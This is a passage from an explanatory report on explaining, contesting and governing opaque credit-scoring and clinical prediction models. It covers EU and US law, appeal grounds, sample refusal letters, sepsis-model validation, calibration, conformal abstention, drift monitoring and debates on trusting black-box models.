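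The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court left the Austrian court to decide whether it would be enough in her case. The Court also required the agency to explain any difference between the result it had reported to her and the result that led to the refusal.

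A court-appointed expert in Austria had wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The Court did not require all this. CK can check her own data through the general right of access, but she may still have to trust the agency's account of how it used them.

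The words "actually applied" still matter in practice, because if one explanation in twenty names the wrong main factor, one applicant in twenty gets an account of a procedure that the lender did not apply. Measuring the average error rate accurately does not help that applicant. The lender should therefore run the model on the changed facts before sending a counterfactual, to confirm that it gives the stated result.

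The Court held that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the affected person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule.

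### Newer European rules and American law

The Consumer Credit Directive covers some decisions that the words "solely automated" exclude. Under Article 18(8), a borrower can ask for an explanation even if an officer made the final decision, as long as the credit check involved automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of that processing and its effect on the decision. The borrower can also ask the lender to review both the assessment and the refusal. The directive works through national laws, so the details vary by country. It does not cover ordinary mortgages.

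The starting date of Article 86 of the AI Act is less clear. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems such as credit assessment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* reports that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. The right therefore seems to apply already. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. The dispute matters little for most borrowers, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

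None of these laws names a technique such as SHAP. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match the AI Act's requirements. It notes that legal requirements usually concern what an explanation contains and whether it is reasonably clear. The ranking can help a lender choose a method, but even a highly ranked method can still give an applicant a false explanation.

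American law requires less detail but covers refusals by both people and models. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days to notify the applicant. It must state the specific main reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. It may not just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. However, the official commentary allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

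*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) interprets the Act as ruling out any black box whose main factors nobody can isolate. This standard is useful, but a lender can nearly always produce a list of factors, and the list depends on which applicants the lender uses for comparison. For credit scores, the official commentary accepts a comparison with applicants who only just passed or with all applicants. These comparisons can give different main reasons for the same refusal, as can different reference groups in SHAP.

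In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, proposed ending liability under the regulation for practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. The proposal concerned discrimination and left the duty to give reasons in place.

### Why an odd explanation does not prove a mistake

An explanation that meets these standards may still not help the applicant win an appeal. Freiesleben and colleagues define what the applicant would have to show. Let y be 1 if the applicant would in fact default, x the applicant's true facts, and x̃ the facts on the lender's record. Let p(x) be the true probability of default for people with facts x, f the lender's model, and τ the cutoff. Three decisions can then come apart:

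ideal decision: refuse if y = 1

warranted decision: refuse if p(x) > τ

actual decision: refuse if f(x̃) > τ

A refusal is "normatively contestable" if it differs from the ideal decision, and "epistemically contestable" if it differs from the warranted one. Both standards are based on the lender's own aims, so they don't cover the complaint that a 20% cutoff is too strict. An applicant needs indirect evidence to show that a refusal fails either standard, because nobody can observe the outcome y in advance or the probability p(x) directly.

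An explanation that conflicts with common sense can show that a model is flawed without showing that its decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on 800 German credit records. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight, which implies that asking for more money makes someone a better risk. The model is clearly flawed, but the mistake could be the approval at 1,382 marks rather than the refusal at 1,344.

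Suppose each applicant has a score x between 0 and 1 that equals their true probability of repaying, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 50%. For scores below 0.5, the lender's model wrongly estimates this probability as 2x. The lender then correctly refuses an applicant with a score of 0.20, whose estimate is 40%, but wrongly approves one with a score of 0.26, whose estimate is 52%. The refused applicant can show that the lender treats two similar people differently, but correcting the error would only take away the other person's loan.

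LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. If its formula fits the model closely enough, a weight with the wrong sign shows that some nearby estimate is inaccurate, but the inaccuracy may not move anyone across the cutoff. If an anchor conflicts with a sound rule, such as "large savings are enough for approval", the model gets some of the cases that fit both wrong. If the applicant also fits the sound rule, the refusal is wrong, but the rule shows this without the anchor.

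The German example does not show how often such conflicts occur. The researchers let the tree grow without limit, and it was right 68% of the time, slightly less than the roughly 70% they would have got by approving everyone. However, their logical point does not depend on the quality of the tree.

### Three kinds of evidence for an appeal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision: incorrect data, overlooked facts and predictive multiplicity. These are not equally strong.

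The clearest case is incorrect data, where the applicant shows that the true facts x differ from the recorded facts x̃ and that the model would decide differently on the true ones. If a missed payment on the applicant's record belongs to someone with the same name, correcting the record lowers the estimate from 42% to 14%, and the lender has to approve the loan or question its own model. To find such errors, applicants need to see their data and, ideally, try a limited number of alternative inputs.

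Overlooked facts, which the researchers call overruling evidence, are facts E outside the model that would change the warranted decision:

decision based on p(x) ≠ decision based on p(x, E)

A loan applicant may have missed payments because a bank's computer failure blocked their account. The principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on everything they know, supports considering the failure. But the lender has no model that includes it, so an officer has to judge its weight, and the applicant has to explain why it matters.

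The researchers support the principle with a theorem that more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. This holds for a cutoff of 50% but not for every cutoff. Suppose all applicants appear to have a 15% risk of default, so a lender with a 20% cutoff approves everyone and is wrong about 15 in 100. New evidence then shows that half have a 5% risk and half a 25% risk. The lender refuses the riskier half and is now wrong about 40 in 100, mostly people who would have repaid. The evidence still helps by the lender's standard, because a 20% cutoff makes sense only if a default costs four times as much as a mistaken refusal. If a mistaken refusal costs one unit, the cost of errors per 100 applicants falls from 60 units to 47.5. An applicant may reasonably care more about the number of mistaken refusals.

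Predictive multiplicity is the most novel ground for appeal. The lender trains, say, 100 models by the same procedure on the same data, varying only choices such as the random starting point. All of them perform well enough for the lender to have used any one of them. The measure of disagreement about an applicant is

θ = the smaller of the share of models that refuse and the share that approve

If 70 models refuse and 30 approve, θ is 30%. Either the 70 or the 30 are wrong, so a model drawn at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person. The lender has to draw the models at random, without looking at the applicant's case, because otherwise it could choose models that agree. A small sample tends to underestimate θ.

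But this describes the procedure, and the refusal may still be correct. If refusal is the warranted decision, the 30 approving models are wrong. Multiplicity shows that the outcome depended on an arbitrary choice, which is a good reason for a person to review the case. Applicants close to the cutoff will often have a high θ whatever the lender does.

### Reopening a case and overturning it

Huang and Grote distinguish information good enough to trigger a review from information good enough to overturn the decision, and they define contestability by the lower standard. Multiplicity meets that standard, and so do some counterfactuals.

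Huang and Grote's best example is discrimination. If a model rejects a job applicant but would have offered the same person an interview had they been of a different race, that counterfactual may be enough to justify a complaint. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical grounds aside, so the example limits the reach of their argument but does not refute it. Counterfactuals can also direct people to overlooked facts. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan patient, presumably because vegan diets contain less iron. The patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron in the body. Once the patient learns that the prediction depends on their diet, they can explain why the pattern does not fit them.

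Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. A mortgage applicant might discover a wrong debt ratio from a counterfactual that happens to mention it, but the bank could much more simply show the applicant the ratio on file.

The larger problem is that many counterfactuals are true of any given refusal, and a lender can choose to give only harmless ones. Checking every possibility soon becomes impractical, because a model may respond to a change in both race and sex but not to a change in either alone. Five protected characteristics give 31 combinations to test. Huang and Grote would let applicants ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The limit is necessary because unlimited queries could let outsiders reconstruct the model or infer private data. Huang and Grote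 admit that case workers cost money and that applicants who understand a model can game it.

Freiesleben and colleagues hold that the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to all three kinds of evidence. The case for access to one's own data is strong, because the Court of Justice of the EU has confirmed that people must be able to check whether their data is correct. The right to express a view supports letting applicants submit overlooked facts, but does not oblige the lender to accept them. The claim is weakest for multiplicity, because the Court has not required anyone to train or disclose alternative models. Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that the usual explanation methods alone cannot satisfy the right to contest a decision. This is compatible with the Court's remark about varying the data, because an explanation can meet the duty to inform without giving the applicant grounds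 to win a challenge.

### Two letters to the same applicant

A lender that uses the eight-row table could send this letter for recourse:

> On 16 November we refused your loan application because we estimated a 42% risk that you would not repay. We refuse applications above 20%. Either of two changes would be enough if your other details stay the same. If you reduce your debts from €9,200 to €8,000 or less, the estimate will fall to 17%. If you wait until April 2027 and miss no more payments, the payment you missed in March 2026 will no longer count, and the estimate will fall to 14%. We will apply the same model and cutoff to you until 30 June 2027.

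The promise in the last sentence matters because the applicant may spend months following advice that a new version of the model would make worthless. A letter for contesting the refusal needs different information:

> On 16 November we refused your loan application. Our model estimated a 42% risk that you would not repay, and we refuse applications above 20%. No member of staff reviewed the result. The model used three facts: your income of €20,000, from your application form; your debts of €9,200, from the credit register; and a missed payment of €85 to a phone company in March 2026, also from the register. With debts of €8,000 or less, the estimate would have been 17%. Without the missed payment, it would have been 14%. We would have approved the loan in either case. If any of these facts is wrong, you can send us evidence, and we will correct the record, run the model again and reply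 within ten working days. You can also test up to ten changes to these facts on our website. If we have overlooked something, such as a dispute with the phone company or a new job, you can tell us, and a loan officer with the power to approve the loan will consider it and give you reasons for the outcome. We trained 100 versions of this model that are about equally accurate; 96 would have led us to refuse your application and 4 to approve it.

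Both letters contain reasons specific enough for American law, though the lender would have to add the standard notices, such as the name of the agency that supervises it. The recourse letter would probably not meet EU requirements. It describes how different facts would have changed the result, but it does not mention that the model used the applicant's income, and it offers no review. The other letter describes the data, the effect of changing them and how to get a human decision, so it probably meets both the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and Article 18(8). The sentence about the 100 models goes beyond what any court has required. For a network with a hundred inputs, the lender would have to put the full list of data in an attachment and keep the letter short.

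Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, recommends plain-language letters of this kind together with a predictable way to get a decision reviewed. Abiri cites research by Tyler showing that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authority explains them intelligibly. A clear letter could therefore also persuade someone to accept a mistaken refusal. The number of errors that the letters help applicants find in a sample of past refusals is a better measure than how readily applicants accept the decisions.

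The lender could combine the two letters, but the facts on file and the offer of a review should come before the advice. Otherwise, an applicant might pay off €1,200 of debt to offset a phone bill on their file that belongs to somebody else.

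## Managing the opacity that remains

A lender can accurately tell a refused applicant which changes would have led to an approval without knowing why its hundred-input network weighs debt the way it does. The lender also can't tell from the network how applicants will fare in a recession. But it can limit the harm this remaining opacity causes, through some measures taken before launch and others that continue for as long as the network is in use.

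### Testing at new sites and times

When people can't read a model, they can't see whether it relies on a quirk of the place its training data came from. The main protection is external validation, which means testing the model on data from other places or later dates. The lender would hold out a whole region and the most recent year for testing, because a random sample of its old records would share the quirks of the rest.

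Such a test can stop a project. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes an example in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). A large bank built a learned model for its trading business but kept its existing model, because the new one did not consistently perform better and its training data did not represent the data it would be used on. Medical regulators often ask for less. *Stop comparing spells* (Mangalam and Kiyono, 2026) cites analyses showing that many medical devices won American clearance on past records from a single site.

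One well-documented failure is a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a weighted sum, which people can read, but it was proprietary, so outsiders had to judge it mainly by its results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent tests on 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Earlier research cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that, at standard alert thresholds, the model caught 33% of the admitted patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of its warnings were right.

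In 2022, Epic released a revised version, built from boosted trees, that hospitals can tune to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the revised version, without local tuning, on 31,951 visits at Tufts Medicine, near Boston.

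| Version | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Epic's own, three sites | 0.76–0.83 |
| Original | Independent tests, pooled | 0.65 |
| Original | Four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| Revised | Epic's own, three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| Revised | Four health systems, tuned locally | 0.82–0.92 |
| Revised | Tufts, one result per visit | 0.86 |
| Revised | Tufts, every prediction | 0.62 |
| Revised | Tufts, every prediction, repeat alerts muted | 0.53 |

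The revision performed better than the original at all four health systems. One likely fault of the original was its use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a warning based on the order comes too late to be useful. More than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

The three Tufts figures describe the same model in the same hospitals. The 0.86 comes from a common method that uses only the highest score from each visit, taken from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never had sepsis, from the whole stay. The 0.62 comes from asking every hour whether sepsis would follow within eight hours, which is closer to how nurses encounter the alerts. Counted hourly, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. When the researchers muted repeat alerts for eight hours, the model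 did barely better than chance, because early false alerts silenced later alerts nearer the onset of sepsis. Tuning may help, as Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over the next 12 hours. They also recommend muting, to spare the staff. The Tufts result suggests that a hospital should test its muting rule as carefully as the model.

Success at one site does not guarantee success at another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. A live test can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Doctors who receive an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, which researchers use as part of their definition of a sepsis case. Tufts avoided this by running the model without showing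 the scores to anyone who treated the patients.

### Calibration

External validation often measures only how well a model ranks people, without checking its calibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 15 in 100 borrowers with an estimated risk of 15% default. If a lender halved every estimate from a calibrated model, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but with a cutoff of 20% the lender would approve people whose true risk was almost 40%.

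To check calibration, the validator groups test borrowers by their estimates and counts the defaults in each group. Suppose 240 of 1,000 borrowers with estimates near 15% defaulted. The lender can then replace 15% with 24% wherever it appears, and so refuse loans it would have approved. Calibration therefore protects people from acting on a misleading number. The revised Epic score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a probability, so a doctor who read a score of 30 as a 30% risk would be mistaken.

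Calibration does not reveal differences in risk within a group. The 1,000 borrowers at 24% could be 500 people with a risk of 8% and 500 with a risk of 40%, and the lender would refuse them all. The lender also cannot check its estimates for the kinds of people it has always refused.

### Abstaining on uncertain cases

A lender can have the network refer hard-to-predict applicants to an officer. Choosing which applicants to refer is difficult because nobody knows what the network's confidence is based on. Conformal prediction makes that choice using only the network's past errors.

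Take 99 past borrowers whose records the builders kept out of the training. Each gets an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. A borrower with an estimated default risk of 12% gets 0.12 after repaying and 0.88 after defaulting. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest. For a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest, because 0.9 × 100 = 90. In general, with n borrowers and a permitted error rate of α, it is the kth smallest, where

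k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.70. For each new applicant, the program keeps every outcome whose error score would be no more than 0.70. At an estimated risk of 12%, it keeps "repay" (0.12) and drops "default" (0.88). At 42% it keeps both (0.42 and 0.58), and the network abstains. The guarantee is

Pr(the true outcome is among those kept) ≥ 90%

If the new applicant comes from the same population as the 99 borrowers, the applicant's error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 90 of those places are within the cut-off. This proof does not depend on how the network works, which makes the method attractive for opaque models.

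The 90% is an average over applicants and over all the sets of 99 borrowers the lender might have drawn. With any one set, the true rate will usually lie between 83% and 95%. A set of 999 narrows the range to about 88% to 92%.

The program can reach its target on average and still miss nearly every default. Suppose that 89 of the 99 borrowers repaid, all with scores below 0.70, and that the other 10 defaulted, with scores of 0.70 or more. The 90th smallest score is then the lowest among the defaulters. The program keeps the true outcome for all the borrowers who repaid, but only for one defaulter in ten.

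The lender can prevent this by setting a separate cut-off for each outcome. For the 89 who repaid, 0.9 × 90 = 81, and the 81st smallest score might be 0.25. For the 10 defaulters, 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the cut-off is their largest score, say 0.95. The program now sorts applicants like this:

| Estimated risk | Outcomes kept | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Repay | The network approves |
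| 5% to 25% | Both | An officer |
| Above 25% | Default | The network refuses |

Officers get far more cases because there are only ten past defaults to work from. With fewer than nine, the lender could not set a usable cut-off for defaulters. It could set separate cut-offs for regions or age groups in the same way, given enough borrowers in each. It could not set one for an individual, because that would require enough past borrowers exactly like that person.

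The guarantee also fails when the data change. In a recession, more people with low estimates default, so the error scores rise while the cut-off stays the same. The program might then keep the true outcome only 80% of the time, and its output would look no different. Even when the guarantee holds, abstaining helps only if officers judge the difficult cases better than the network does.

### Limits on use

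The simplest protection against unknown behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is to avoid using the model in them. A lender that has tested its network on loans below €10,000 to people with two years of credit history can restrict it to those loans. The lender can also limit the damage from each error, for example by letting the network approve applications but leaving every refusal to an officer.

Limits on a model's use have a downside that the lender should measure. Epic recommends that hospitals disregard the revised model's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because the scores vary too much. At the University of Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that hour and had no blood count available, so the model could not produce a usable warning for them. A limit also doesn't prevent errors inside the permitted range. Staff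 will ignore a limit that exists only in a manual, so the software should withhold scores that fall outside the limit.

### Monitoring for drift

A model that passed every test at launch can still become less accurate as conditions change. Hatherley gives examples from hospitals: new record software may format the same facts differently, wealthier people may move into a poor district and bring different illnesses, and a celebrity's diagnosis may lead many worried people to be tested for a rare disease. Someone who could read the model might foresee which of these changes would matter, but an institution using an opaque model has to watch for all of them.

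The lender can immediately compare this month's applications with the training records, and should investigate a sudden jump in average debt or missing entries. Comparing predicted with actual defaults is more informative but slower. If 1,000 loans each have an estimated 10% risk of default, the lender expects about 100 defaults. More than 120 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, if defaults are independent of one another. The Financial Stability Board prefers institutions to set such thresholds before they see the results, and to have staff who did not build the model do the monitoring.

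By the time borrowers default, though, the lender may have made another year's worth of bad loans. Total defaults can also look normal while the network overestimates the risk in one town and underestimates it in another. In hospitals, a useful model can appear to fail, because the record shows a false alarm when an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection before it becomes sepsis. Wong and colleagues note that there is no standard way to deal with changes in clinicians' behaviour after a model goes into use.

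### When an update changes the model

The usual way to correct drift is to retrain the model on newer data, but this creates what Hatherley calls update opacity, the inability of experts to explain why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same case. Two hospitals that tune the same model separately can also end up with copies that give different outputs for identical patients.

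This matters most to people who knew the old version well, because what they had learned about when to trust it may now be wrong. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues in which updates sharply reduced the performance of people working with a model until they learned how the new version behaved. The same could easily happen with the sepsis model. Published tests of the original used alert thresholds of 5, 6 and 8, whereas the revised version needed thresholds between 14 and 37 to catch 60% of cases. A nurse who had learned to worry at a score of 8 would have had to learn a new threshold.

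Hatherley considers three remedies. The first, bi-factual explanation, compares two real events to explain why the current version of a model gave a patient one diagnosis when the earlier version gave a similar patient another. Researchers have done little to develop such explanations, which would be approximations, like other post-hoc explanations. The second, dynamic model reporting, gives users an "update card" after every change, with the new error rates, changes in the training population and any new limitations. This becomes impractical if the model changes every other day, and a general description doesn't explain to a doctor why the advice on one patient is different. Both remedies also give busy people more to read.

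The third remedy is to choose updates that preserve what users have learned. The measure is

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

Suppose the old network was right about 800 of 1,000 test applicants, the new one is right about 850, and both are right about the same 740. Compatibility is then 740 / 800 = 92.5%. The update corrects 110 errors but makes 60 new ones, in cases where officers had good reason to trust the advice. The lender could choose a version with fewer new errors, but it would usually be somewhat less accurate overall. Measuring compatibility also requires knowing the right answers, and doctors have no agreed definitive test for sepsis.

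Hatherley concludes that interpretable models may often be the best choice until better remedies exist. With a point score, an officer can compare the old and new scoring keys directly. Hatherley also argues that ordinary post-hoc explanations give no insight into an update because they describe only the current version. That seems too strong, since a lender that keeps the old version can run both on the same applicant and compare the explanations. Before the switch, it can also run both on last month's applications and show officers where the decisions differ, though this would not tell them why.

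### Logs, automatic stops and a fallback

Suppose the lender discovers in June that the credit register has been counting some debts twice since March. To find the people it wrongly refused, the lender needs a log of every decision, with the inputs, the estimate, the model version and what the officer did. It also needs the log to rerun those cases and tell which version was responsible. The log shows what went into the model and what came out, but not why the model produced that estimate, and nobody will check it until someone notices the fault.

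An automatic stop limits the harm done while people still disagree about the cause. The lender could set its system to suspend automatic approvals whenever the monthly count of defaults passes 120, or whenever a tenth of applications arrive with a field missing. The Financial Stability Board describes "kill switches" that range from complete shutdown to a gradual return to human operation. A stop cannot undo the loans already made, and it won't react to a fault that stays below the threshold. It can also go off by mistake, which disrupts lending if nothing is ready to replace the model.

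The fallback is whatever takes over from the model, such as the lender's old point score. The lender measured the accuracy gap between the score and the network when it chose the network, and that gap indicates what each month on the fallback will cost. People also need to practise using the fallback regularly, because they come to depend on the model. In the field study described below, a radiologist whose software failed to load messaged the technician, telephoned, put the scan aside to wait, and finally wrote the report reluctantly. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals relied on the models too much to switch off the alerts.

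### Three radiology departments

Most plans for managing opacity also rely on a person who checks the model's advice. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed 40 radiologists doing this in three departments of a large American hospital, for more than 500 hours over ten months. Each department had a neural network that gave no reasons for its results, and the radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at its result. The radiologist's opinion differed from the network's result in most of the cases the researchers saw.

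Only the lung cancer group regularly worked the results into their diagnoses. Their tool circled possible nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, on CT scans. When it circled something unexpected, the radiologist zoomed in on the spot, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, and changed the contrast to judge the size, shape and density of the tissue. The radiologist also checked earlier scans for changes. After these checks, the radiologist accepted the mark, rejected it or combined it with the original opinion. One doctor with three unexpected marks rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call these checks "AI interrogation practices". The checks took more time from already overstretched radiologists, though one thought them "worth the extra time".

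Each member of the breast cancer group saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. They glanced at the areas their tool had marked and usually dismissed them as false alarms. If the tool had not marked an area that worried them, they disregarded the missing mark as well.

The third group estimated children's bone age by comparing a single hand X-ray with textbook images one year apart in age. Their tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, and they could not see how anyone would arrive at such a figure. When it disagreed with them, they looked again at the same X-ray and textbook, and rarely changed their minds.

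The lung radiologists never learned why the tool had circled a spot, but they treated each circle as a claim to check on the scan. The bone-age group had no further evidence to consult. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the groups differed because of time pressure, the richness of the images and how far each tool could reduce the radiologists' own uncertainty. The study cannot separate these causes because it covered only one department of each kind. It also does not establish that the lung group's diagnoses became more accurate. The researchers say it is unclear whether the breast group did harm by ignoring the tool, because they lacked long-term records of patients' health.

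A loan officer is in much the same position as the bone-age group, with nothing to check a 24% risk of default against.

### Doubts about the human in the loop

The Financial Stability Board calls human oversight meaningful only if the people involved have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The breast radiologists had the authority to intervene but not the time. At Tufts' rate of false alerts, a nurse who spent five minutes on each would lose two hours for every true alert. In the experiments on automation bias, even experts with time to think often followed wrong advice.

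*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board had questioned human-in-the-loop checks and suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more. The executives were discussing generative AI, so their doubts don't necessarily apply to credit scores, and they did not reject the checks outright. The Financial Stability Board's consultation report, published three weeks later, still describes human approval of every decision as suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, as with health insurance claims. It adds that institutions and individuals remain accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring.

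Banks and insurers raised a related objection at three roundtables summarised by the Bank of England (2026). Participants thought that AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes, and less on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. The firms have an interest in this, since they pay for validation. But the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar concern among members of its AI forum, and the practical point is hard to dispute, because an agent can take hundreds of steps in the time a person needs to review one.

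Accountability and review protect against different failures. An executive who is accountable for losses has a reason to pay for tests, stops and a fallback, but will never see the file of an applicant whom the network wrongly refused. Only a reviewer can catch that error, and the lender should measure how often its reviewers catch such errors. The Financial Stability Board suggests investigating people who approve every recommendation an AI agent makes. Frequent agreement alone proves little, so a better test is to mix 20 fictitious applications, each with obviously wrong advice from the model, into the officers' normal work. If the officers catch only 3, the lender should give them fewer cases and evidence they can check, or stop counting their review as a safeguard.

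## Arguments for and against relying on a model nobody can explain

Even if a hospital tests an opaque model, monitors it and keeps a fallback ready, its doctors still won't know why the model recommends surgery for a particular patient. People disagree about whether good enough tests make that ignorance acceptable. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend over six years.

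Blackman and Veerapen mostly side with the defenders of opaque models, but they see a compelling case against letting such models act alone. They complain that critics often treat a model nobody can explain as if it also made decisions on its own. The narrower and harder question is whether a professional may rely on advice that comes without reasons.

### The precedent of medicine

Blackman and Veerapen identify the philosopher Alex John London as the leading defender of relying on models nobody can explain. London begins by pointing out that doctors often know little about why treatments work. People took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and psychiatrists prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without being sure why it works. Doctors accept such treatments because trials show that patients benefit. London thinks the results of rigorous tests are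 often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them.

Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast and the chest muscles beneath it, on the theory that taking out more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that patients lived just as long after less drastic operations.

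Insisting on explanations can also lead to deaths if the explainable model is less accurate. Suppose 1,000 of the people a hospital screens have a disease, and an opaque model would find 900 of them while a readable one would find 870. A hospital that chooses the readable model leaves 30 more people undiagnosed, and on London's view it needs to show what those people get in return.

Blackman and Veerapen argue that a demand for explainability can never improve performance, because explainable models are a subset of all possible models:

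best accuracy among explainable models ≤ best accuracy among all models

This inequality holds for the best models that could exist. But a hospital has to choose among models it can train on limited data, and a flexible model may fit coincidences in that data that a simpler one would miss. The hospital can't use the inequality to work out how much accuracy, if any, it would lose with a simpler model. It has to measure the gap, as it would to check Rudin's claim that readable models are usually good enough. Greater accuracy also doesn't guarantee healthier patients, since a doctor may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

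Unlike the researchers who found the asthma rule, London argues that anyone who knew the records came from treated patients could have foreseen, without reading the model, the danger of using it to allocate care. That is a fair point about the general danger, but the researchers learned that asthma patients in particular were at risk by reading the rule.

### Computational reliabilism

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer computational reliabilism, a theory of why tests can justify belief. It is a form of reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who sees a cat in good light is justified in believing that a cat is there, even without knowing how eyes work. Similarly, a doctor can be justified in trusting a program's chemotherapy dose because the program is reliable.

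Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations would give the doctor a better justification for relying on the model. If a second program explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to an untested explanation. It is weaker against one with a measured error rate, and it doesn't apply to a point score, which needs no second program. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent, writing in one place that trust does not require transparency and in another that transparency is "necessary, although not sufficient".

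The theory depends on what counts as evidence of reliability. In 2021, Durán and Jongsma accepted four indicators:

- verification and validation, which compare a program's output with known solutions and with real data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of the model's simplifications
- a history of successful and failed implementations
- expert knowledge

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, expands these into three types of indicator. The last column applies them to the lender.

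| Type of indicator | What it includes | Example for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Error rates, data handling, tests on unfamiliar data | The network predicts defaults well in a region kept out of the training |
| Scientific practice | Established concepts and theories, experts' part in the design | Credit specialists check the inputs and the definition of default |
| Social scrutiny | Replication, debate, agreement with accepted knowledge | Outside researchers repeat the tests and publish objections |

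Durán considers a system reliable if it would usually be right across an appropriate range of cases, which is a stronger requirement than a good record so far. No single indicator guarantees reliability, and how much each one counts depends on the setting.

Accuracy alone is not enough to justify relying on a model nobody can explain. In 2016, the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photos to distinguish people wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions. It reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not just memorisation. Durán still considers the system unreliable because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network used nothing from research on crime.

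This requirement makes computational reliabilism more demanding than relying on test results alone. A network trained on raw records may perform very well but contain little established knowledge. Durán accepts such systems if experts then check their output against what is already known. Pharmacologists can do this for a proposed drug, but a loan officer can hardly do it for a predicted 24% risk of default. Durán also does not settle how to weigh conflicting indicators, so two institutions could apply the theory to the same network and reach opposite conclusions.

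Even when a prediction is reliable, someone still has to decide what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe a model that predicts sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms to avoid needless side effects. Both believe the prediction and put safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to keep deliberating about a model's recommendations.

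### The double-standard argument

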